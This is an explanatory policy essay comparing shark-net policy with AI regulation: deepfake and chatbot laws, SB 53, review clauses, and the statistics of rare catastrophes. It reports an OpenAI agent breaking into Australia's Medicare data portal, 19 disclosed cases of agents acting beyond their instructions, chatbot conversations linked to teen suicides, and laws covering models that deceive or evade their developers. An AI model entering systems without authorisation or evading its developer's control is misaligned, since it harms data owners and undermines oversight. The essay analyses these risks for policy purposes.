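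Holland concluded that killing sharks near the site of an attack "makes no sense". Local news covered his findings widely, and the bill failed. Native Hawaiians regard certain tiger sharks as guardian spirits, and legislators took that more seriously than they had in the 1950s, which helped defeat the bill. Requests for restraint from people who had survived bites also helped. Jim Cook, who chaired a regional fishery council, was unpersuaded and asked how many wild dogs would be left in a Honolulu park if dogs had attacked 30 people there in ten years.

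Cook had a point, because Holland's tracking is evidence against hunting a culprit near a beach, but not against killing enough sharks over a wide area to reduce their numbers. Hawaii's earlier culls had come closer to the second approach, without measurable success. Hawaii's legislators also had an easier decision than Minns, because they only had to refuse a new programme and nobody could accuse them of taking protection away.

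Queensland has similar tracking data but interpreted it differently. About 21 per cent of the tiger sharks that crews tagged and released returned to the area, on average after 155 days, as did 31 per cent of the bull sharks, on average after 92 days. KPMG treated these returns as a possible continuing risk to swimmers. But most of the sharks did not return, and those that did were away for months on average, so releasing a shark offshore may give a beach much of the protection that killing it would.

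The largest change to Queensland's programme came from outside the state government. In 2017 Humane Society International Australia challenged the permit that allowed the state to catch sharks in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, and in 2019 a federal tribunal rewrote the permit's conditions. Crews must now avoid killing sharks as far as possible, tag the dangerous ones before releasing them, and use no more than 131 drumlines. The state also had to try SMART drumlines and then phase them in. The federal government contributed 5 million dollars for research and trials of non-lethal methods.

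The ruling does not cover zones around Cairns, Townsville and other ports, where contractors can still kill target sharks. Between 2021 and 2024 the programme killed 1,500 target sharks and relocated 168 within the marine park. Queensland has declined to adopt the newer drumlines outside the park, so the tribunal changed the state's practice without persuading it that the change was right. But the permit expires in April 2027, and the state will then have to justify its methods in the park again.

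New South Wales has also removed nets when the stakes were lower. *The shark mitigation measures in place at NSW beaches* (MacKenzie and Simmonds, 2026) reports that the state pulled five nets from the north coast in 2018 after they had caught 420 animals, only 11 of them target sharks. Those nets were a trial, so their removal was expected. At Balmoral, on Sydney's north shore, the nets came out in 2008, and North Shore Lorikeet's *A ping pong net on a footy field* reports no attacks there since. Seventeen years without an attack at one beach proves little about safety, since most netted beaches have also had none in that time. But the Balmoral case does show that a government can remove a net without voters punishing it at the next election.

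### Review dates in AI laws

Some critics of AI regulation worry that precautions will outlast the reasons for them. It is too early to tell whether that will happen with most of the main AI rules, but their texts show whether lawmakers planned for it.

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has many review dates but no general expiry date. The European Commission must consider each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole law. In those reports, it must pay particular attention to regulators' resources, penalties, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market, which are all easier to count than harms prevented. The Commission's power to amend the high-risk list lasts five years, then renews automatically unless the European Parliament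 or the member states object.

California's law on the most advanced AI models, signed in September 2025, requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, creates an office that will publish annual reports. Neither law has a general expiry date. Companies could abandon the White House Accord of September 2026 without a vote in any legislature, because its commitments are voluntary.

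Queensland's experience suggests that review dates do little on their own. The state reviews its shark plan every four years, and in 2024 the reviewers advised it to reduce the harm its gear does. The government expanded its use of the gear despite this advice. The reef permit is a stronger check because it expires unless it is renewed.

AI rules may be easier to relax than shark nets are to remove. EU legislators have already amended the AI Act to postpone duties on high-risk systems that were due to begin in August 2026. Large companies have money at stake in AI rules and can press for changes, whereas shark nets mainly harm turtles, rays and sharks, which depend on charities to argue for them. Officials are also harder to blame for the effects of relaxing an AI rule than for those of removing a net. If a shark bites a swimmer soon after a beach's net is removed, people will readily connect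 the two, but someone wrongly refused a loan may never learn that a rule would have helped.

An expiry clause would make lawmakers justify an AI rule again, but it would suit some rules better than others. Lawmakers reviewing a rule on biased credit scoring would have years of complaints and court cases to examine. A rule against a rare catastrophe would probably come up for renewal after years without one, and its opponents could say it had never been needed.

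## What has set off AI rules, and which harms they address

The best-documented case of a film changing computer policy concerns *WarGames*, although people who think films distort AI policy usually have *The Terminator* in mind. President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. In the film, a teenager dials into a military computer, believes he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, Reagan described the plot to a room of officials and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers from intruders. The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructs the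 episode in *Dark Territory* (2016).

The chain of events is far clearer than in the story about President Biden and *Mission: Impossible*, but *WarGames* did not mislead Reagan about the danger. Its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had warned in 1967 that outsiders could get into networked computers. The film brought that warning to Reagan, who had not heard it. In the same summer, the FBI traced break-ins at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital to a group of young people in Milwaukee.

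The serious objections to the directive concerned its remedy, which gave the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, a leading role in protecting civilian computers. In 1987 Congress assigned much of that work to a civilian agency.

### Killer robots and Asimov's laws

The evidence that fiction has shaped AI policy is weaker. Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using film images to frighten people. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested that accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results on the politics site Good Authority. They checked whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's attitudes to the weapons, and asked everyone which of a list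 of hit films and series they had seen. Half were asked about the films and series before giving their opinion, to bring science fiction to mind, and half were asked afterwards.

Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. The link with viewing habits may only mean that people who like such films also tend to distrust such weapons. The reminder's effect is harder to dismiss, but it appeared only among the most devoted fans, and a researcher who checks several subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance. When Carpenter and Young let people explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

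International relations scholars identified the stories about intelligent machines in the first two Terminator films, then looked for them in the written contributions that the United States made to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2022. They found the hopeful stories, in which machines protect people from harm, carry out human commands and use force with superhuman accuracy. In the second film, for example, a reprogrammed Terminator guards a boy. A government that is wary of new rules could therefore also draw on the films, but the comparison doesn't show that the United States did, because an army that wanted accurate weapons would praise accuracy even if the films had never been made. As with the "Jaws effect", in which politicians explain shark bites with a film's plot, we can learn little from the resemblance about what officials would have decided without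 the films.

The European Parliament openly cited fiction in its 2017 text on civil law rules for robots, according to Yadav's *Science Fiction as the Blueprint*, a 2024 brief for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. The discussion opened with references to *Frankenstein* and to Karel Čapek, the Czech author who introduced the word "robot". The Parliament also recommended treating Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as directed at the people who design, produce and operate robots. In Asimov's stories, the laws forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey people, and let it protect itself only if the first two laws allow. Many of his plots are about how the laws go wrong.

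The Parliament also asked the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots in the long run. Yadav thinks this assumed that robots might become sentient. It may not have, since a company has legal status without being sentient, and such a status can help settle who pays for damage. The Commission never proposed one, so the most explicit use of science fiction in European AI policy had no effect on the law. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality.

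Fiction might still shape what citizens can imagine. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none in technical subjects, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and asked separately what the student expected. Students described bad futures easily, often by naming a film ("Like the Matrix!"). Their good futures were vague or amounted to better household robots. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them.

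Hardly any of the students expected the films to come true. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the rest thought it greatly exaggerated a grain of truth, and they placed the worst scenarios a century or two away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative. This supports Eliezer Yudkowsky's suspicion that films can make a danger look silly. Vicsek and Pinter similarly suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot. A sample of sixty students cannot show how common this reaction is. The second group, who had used tools such as ChatGPT, relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions.

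### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Some specialists think the dramatic stories do harm even when nobody believes them. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarked that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this does not mean superintelligence is the greatest risk. This is a mild form of the diversion argument, that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms.

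Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about present harms such as bias, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

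In the first experiment, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They then realised this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about each separately. In June they put all the questions to another 4,800 Americans. The table gives the estimated effect of the catastrophe headlines on people's ratings.

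| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If fear of extinction displaced other fears, the last three rows would show negative numbers. Only one does, with a fall of 0.42 in May. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction about three or four of 69 false hypotheses would pass by chance. The June figure for impact, +0.11, has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so a drop of more than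 about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Most of the apparent increases in worry about present harms also failed the correction. The catastrophe headlines clearly raised concern about catastrophe but had no consistent effect on other concerns.

People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, and rated the two about equally bad if they happened. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to the harm AI already does.

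A large limit of the experiments is that nobody had to give anything up. A person can rate two dangers equally high, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. The first two experiments did ask people to rank dangers and to support or sign a petition, but the published test of displacement is based on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

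### Budgets, newspapers and committees

Government responses to the extinction warnings of spring 2023 offer some evidence on whether such warnings divert attention from other harms. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the diversion argument better, because three of its four roundtables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers. Its organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to harms such as bias.

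Funding for work on AI's present harms did not obviously fall either. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, received a five-year grant of $570,000 from the Ford Foundation in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, about four times as much a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, received over $600 million, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Both causes were growing. These figures do not show how much campaigners against bias would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

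News coverage gives the diversion argument less support than its advocates might expect. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI from national outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the 16,312 articles that described some harm, they counted how many mentioned each kind:

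| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk got about a seventh as much coverage as societal risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent against 6.8) and environmental harm less often. These figures are rough because paywalls and dead links removed about three quarters of the articles the team wanted, an AI model did most of the sorting, and a front-page story counts the same as a paragraph on page 14. The sample ends two years before the warnings of autumn 2026.

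Newspapers and researchers also rank AI's dangers differently. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage with the academic papers behind a large catalogue of AI risks. Journalists gave more prominence to misinformation and deliberate misuse than the papers did. The amount of coverage, whether heavy or light, is a poor measure of harm. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, summarises OECD work on AI incidents in the media and recommends treating reports as an early warning of what will reach the political agenda.

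American state legislators seem to pay even less attention to catastrophe than journalists do. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared the risks in all 18 reports that state AI committees had published with those in the research literature. Misinformation came up about equally often, in 44 per cent of the reports and 46 per cent of the research. None of the reports discussed AI that pursues its own goals or acts against human ones, which came up in 48 per cent of the research. Only 13 per cent of the reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 per cent of the research.

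This supports the complaint, from those worried about catastrophe, that lawmakers neglect risks they have not seen, but it is weak evidence that attention to present harms causes the neglect. The committees gave more space to AI's benefits than to risks of any kind, so enthusiasm for AI may have displaced catastrophic risk, if anything did. The reports are also poor predictors of legislation. California's 2023 committee report is one of the 18, and two years later the state passed a law on catastrophic risk.

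### Five sets of rules

A fairer test of whether vivid events misdirect AI rules is to ask what prompted particular rules and whether they address the harm. These five rules cover elections, children, catastrophe and runaway agents, and different things prompted them.

| Rules | What set them off | Harm they target | Evidence of its size | Whether they reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election-deepfake laws in 28 American states | A viral doctored video in 2019, then a fake call from President Biden in 2024 | Voters deceived by faked images and voices | Many fakes, no result known to have turned on one | Partly; many AI adverts carry no label |
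| Companion-chatbot laws such as California's SB 243 | Suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots | Self-harm, and sexual material shown to minors | Several deaths, no reliable rate | Crisis procedures may; reminders probably don't |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Expert warnings and a vetoed bill | Mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | No such disaster, and estimates that differ enormously | Indirectly, through disclosure and incident reports |
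| Australia's planned response to the Medicare breach | An AI agent's entry into a government portal | Agents that go beyond their instructions | Minor direct effects, but similar cases elsewhere | Depends on rules still in preparation |
| White House Accord | Probably the alarm of September 2026 | Failures of AI companies' internal controls | The same uncertainty as for SB 53 | Depends on auditors and standards |

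No film appears in the second column. Vivid triggers don't always involve minor harms, since the chatbot laws followed children's deaths. The rules aimed at the largest possible harm did not follow a disaster, which is evidence against the idea that lawmakers act only on what they have seen.

### Deepfakes and elections

Texas and California passed the first election-deepfake laws in 2019, the same year a video of Nancy Pelosi, slowed down with ordinary editing to make her sound drunk, spread across social media. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a recorded call in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Only five states had election-deepfake laws then, but 26 did by the end of 2025. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* puts the number at 28, most of them requiring disclosure instead of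 banning the material. This rapid spread suggests that the call acted as a focusing event, although ChatGPT's arrival had already made AI a popular subject for bills.

The Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind the call 6 million dollars under existing law, without relying on the new laws. This is one reason Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the critics of superintelligence policy, judged the alarm excessive in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a 2024 analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every use of AI that the magazine *WIRED* had recorded in that year's elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without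 AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Crude fakes made without AI were also far more common than AI fakes, about seven times as common in one American count.

They concluded that demand limits political misinformation more than supply does, because people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* likewise argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. *Don't Panic Yet*, a longer treatment by the same researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that focusing on elections can distract people from AI's other harms. Election deepfakes are therefore a third possible case, alongside rogue machines and biased software, of a vivid danger misdirecting AI regulation.

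The cost argument considers only one fake at a time. At a few hundred dollars each, ten thousand videos would cost millions, and AI makes that volume affordable. The 2024 cases also predate a large increase. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 American political adverts made or enhanced with AI by early September 2026, backed by just under 80 million dollars, up from 33 adverts and about 20 million in May. Spending had passed 137 million dollars by 19 October, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). Most of these adverts came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes.

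Spending on adverts does not show that they deceived anyone. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their effect was yet to be seen. A subtler harm is that people stop believing genuine recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a danger, and Walker (2026) reports experts' worries about it in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. A law against fakes would do little to help a politician whose real recording voters wrongly dismiss as fake.

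Laws requiring AI disclaimers look weak whatever the size of the harm. The Wesleyan researchers found no disclaimer on 69 per cent of the AI adverts, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws. Some of those adverts will have been legal because the state had no rule or the advert deceived nobody.

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, tried to measure the laws' effect directly. They ran detection software on websites, emails and social media posts from the campaigns of 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. They then compared AI use by candidates whose state's law was in force with use by earlier candidates in that state and by candidates elsewhere in the same year. Overall they found no difference. Candidates for federal office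 used slightly less AI, but the team warns that this does not show the laws were the cause.

Part of the result is also in doubt because the software used to spot AI images makes mistakes. The team tested the software, a small OpenAI model, on 340 images that earlier researchers had labelled, half of them as real. The reported error rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 real images, or more than 10 per cent. It flagged only 6.1 per cent of the campaigns' images, so its error rate on campaign photographs is presumably lower, but mistakes could still account for many of the flagged images. That would also help to explain why the team found no disclosure on any of the 505 posts with flagged images that they checked by hand.

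The null result is also weak evidence about deception. The laws mostly cover "materially deceptive" content in the last 30 to 120 days of a campaign, so a candidate who uses a chatbot to polish an "About me" page breaks none of them. Counting deceptive fakes in each state would be a better test.

Disclosure rules have almost no effect on foreign influence operations, because the people running them wouldn't label their content just to comply with an American state's law. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. OpenAI caught them.

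The labels cost advertisers almost nothing, so the main burden is on free speech. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects even AI-generated political misinformation, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down one of California's laws on that ground. Of the five, election-deepfake laws are the best example of a visible danger prompting a weak measure. It is less clear whether elections were the wrong hazard to choose, because a danger that barely mattered in 2024 may have grown since.

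### Chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and later campaigned for SB 243, which the California state senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025. While legislators were considering the bill, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits in January 2026. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists the case among its references.

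Being vivid doesn't make these cases minor, but they don't show how common such harm is. More than 2,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide each year, and in a 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, 72 per cent of teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. If chatbots had no effect, well over a thousand of those who died would still have used one. So the fact that a child had talked to a chatbot shows very little, and the evidence has to come from what the chatbot said. The families' lawsuits rely on transcripts of these conversations.

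OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them were presumably in distress before they opened the app, and a good answer may have helped some. The figure measures how many people a bad answer could hurt, not how many it has hurt, but it suggests that the hazard is far more widespread than shark bites.

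SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is a machine if users might mistake it for a person. When a company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must repeat the reminder at least every three hours and suggest a break. Companies must also have and publish a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Users harmed by a violation can sue.

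The reminders might not have helped Setzer, because Character.AI already displayed a notice above every chat that its characters' words were made up, and he reportedly understood that the character wasn't real. The crisis procedure addresses what went wrong in these cases more directly, if it works in a conversation that has run for months. The annual reports could eventually provide the missing rate.

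The law seems to target the right hazard, and the reminders are a small burden. It would do more harm if companies responded by cutting teenagers off from chatbots that were helping some of them, but nobody has measured that harm.

### Laws for a disaster that has not happened

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, followed the veto of a stricter bill. The legislature passed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes SB 1047 as aimed largely at hypothesised existential risks. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The state senate passed it 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it that September. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists SB 53 as the first American state statute directed at developers of frontier models. New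 York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. This history is closer to John Kingdon's account of lawmaking, in which advocates hold a proposal until a favourable moment, than to a panic.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares Chinese and US emergency rules, the law covers help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act has a similar design and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

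Both laws make a company state its own safety standard for its models. The state can penalise a company for breaking its standard but not for setting a weak one. If an AI takeover is as likely as Paul Christiano thinks, the laws do far too little. If it is very unlikely, they may still be worth having, because their cost is modest. Suppose the frameworks and reports cost companies 50 million dollars a year in total, an invented figure. The laws would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.005 percentage points. For a disaster at the laws' billion-dollar threshold, they would have to cut it by 5 percentage points, which is implausible.

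### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Ministers then began preparing tighter rules.

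The breach was one of 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). A fault that recurs across a company's systems is better evidence of future risk than a single shark bite, so a crackdown is easier to justify than the breach's direct effects alone suggest. The three-month silence is a clearer failure, and a duty to tell the owner of a breached system within days would fix it at little expense.

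California's law would probably not have required a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury, a catastrophic harm, deception of the developer that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, and certain thefts of a model. An agent entering a health database without injuring anyone seems to fit none of these. A law written for disasters can miss the small incidents that might give warning of one. If Australia goes further and restricts what agents may do, it will need stronger evidence than this breach, because the restrictions will burden every business that uses agents without trouble.

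### The White House Accord

The Accord's trigger is harder to identify. President Trump and the companies signed it at the end of September 2026. Earlier that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and public attention to AI risk had surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). The timing suggests that the alarm contributed to the Accord, but the White House had been talking to the same companies for months and might have reached some agreement anyway.

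The commitments focus on the companies' own controls, which makes sense after agents had got past them. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The expense is trivial for firms of this size. The Accord is voluntary, and an auditor who finds a serious fault may have no power to do more than tell the company paying for the audit.

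## Whether a hazard without a track record can be judged like shark bites

California's SB 53 and the White House Accord target disasters that have never happened, so nobody can say from experience whether these measures do too much or too little. Shark attacks are frequent enough to measure. Australia has about 20 a year, and a decade's count of 200 lets us estimate the yearly average to within about 14 per cent either way. Bites in New South Wales have increased two- to fourfold since 1900, but the rate changes over decades and the change is visible in the records.

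The most serious objection to using sharks as a guide to AI is that AI catastrophes have no track record like the count of shark bites, and the systems that might cause one change every few months. Someone who calls the fear of sharks excessive can cite the number of bites, but whether the fear of an AI takeover is excessive is a matter of judgement.

### Counting quiet years

A record without disasters still contains some information, and statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out how much. If n years pass without an event, and the chance is the same each year, they can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance is below about 3/n. When the yearly chance is p, the probability of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a long quiet run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

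(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Years without an event | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

No shark has killed anyone at Durban's beaches since the city installed nets in 1952, so the yearly chance of a death there is probably below about 4 per cent. AI agents that can work alone for hours have existed for three years at most. At 95 per cent confidence, their record rules out only a yearly chance of catastrophe above 63 per cent, and hardly anybody believes the chance is that high. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note for medical researchers, recommends a formula that works at any level of confidence. Even at 80 per cent, three years without a catastrophe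 still allow a yearly chance of up to 42 per cent.

Even 60 years without a disaster would only put an upper limit of 5 per cent on the yearly chance of one. That limit is reassuring at a beach where one swimmer might die, but it would be terrifying for a disaster that could kill a large part of humanity. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 years without a disaster. For human extinction, any record we could read would be clean, because nobody would be alive to read one that included it.

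Drug researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the effect, in how many patients and for how long. The Australian government did not know about the breach of its Medicare portal for three months, so its count of months without a breach would have been wrong. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule's upper limit can also make an effect that nobody has seen look more common than it is. The 63 per cent in the table is the highest chance that the record allows, not evidence that AI is dangerous.

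The rule also assumes that the chance stays the same, as it might for a drug whose recipe never changes. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures the longest software task that a model can finish 80 per cent of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April, when the institute began asking its panel to forecast the year-end figure. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours 6 minutes. Part of that jump depends on when METR ran its test, but the experts had expected roughly the same gain to take eight months.

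Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every year. The first three years will almost certainly pass without a disaster, yet by the eighth year the chance is nearly 13 per cent. The chance might instead fall, if developers learn to control their systems faster than the systems improve. Three quiet years would not show whether the chance was rising or falling.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that better measurement would not solve the problem, because rules change what people do. In Paz's view, laws that sort AI systems into risk categories wrongly assume stable systems and predictable causes. A model that is harmless alone may become dangerous inside a larger chain of decisions, and companies redesign products to escape the stricter categories. Paz offers no data, and the argument is weaker than it seems, since people also adapt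 to shark nets and researchers can still count bites. The argument is still a good reason to keep measuring after a rule takes effect.

### Where the ranking flips

Even without a count, anyone ranking two dangers can ask how likely the rarer one would have to be to outrank the other. Take a harm that kills 1,000 people every year without fail, and a catastrophe that would kill 800 million, about a tenth of humanity. Multiplying the catastrophe's toll by its yearly probability gives the deaths to expect in an average year:

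| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Larger than a harm killing 1,000 a year? | Larger than a harm killing 100,000 a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 800 | No | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 8 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10 | 80 million | Yes | Yes |

The ranking flips at the probability that makes the two columns of deaths equal. That probability is 1 in 800,000 for the smaller harm (1,000 divided by 800 million) and 1 in 8,000 for the larger one.

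A lawmaker also has to ask how much of each danger a rule would remove. If one rule would halve the smaller harm and another would cut the chance of catastrophe by only a hundredth, the first saves 500 lives a year, and the second matches it only if the yearly chance of catastrophe is at least 1 in 16,000. Differences in how much rules can reduce each danger can therefore move the flipping point fiftyfold.

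Mistakes about the odds matter far more for a possible catastrophe than for shark bites, because a tenfold mistake there can reverse its ranking against other dangers. If officials underestimated shark deaths tenfold, Australia would have 20 or 30 a year. That would justify a bigger budget, but drowning would still be the larger danger.

### What the experts think

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems behave as people intend), gave the best-known recent estimate of the risk that AI kills all humans. He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). He considers the risk from existing models low but worries about systems that improve themselves, and he said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

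Other public estimates vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10 to 20 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton up to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that some estimates are close to zero. It also explains that such lists mislead because many people give no date, and some mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of control. It lists Paul Christiano at 46 per cent with no deadline, but in November 2026 he gave about 50 per cent within three years if development went on as fast as possible.

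In a survey, everyone at least answers the same question. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5 per cent, but a minority with high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who were asked nearly the same question but told to assume that development would go ahead unimpeded. People who attend such an event are hardly typical, and it took place more than two years later, after AI had improved a great deal.

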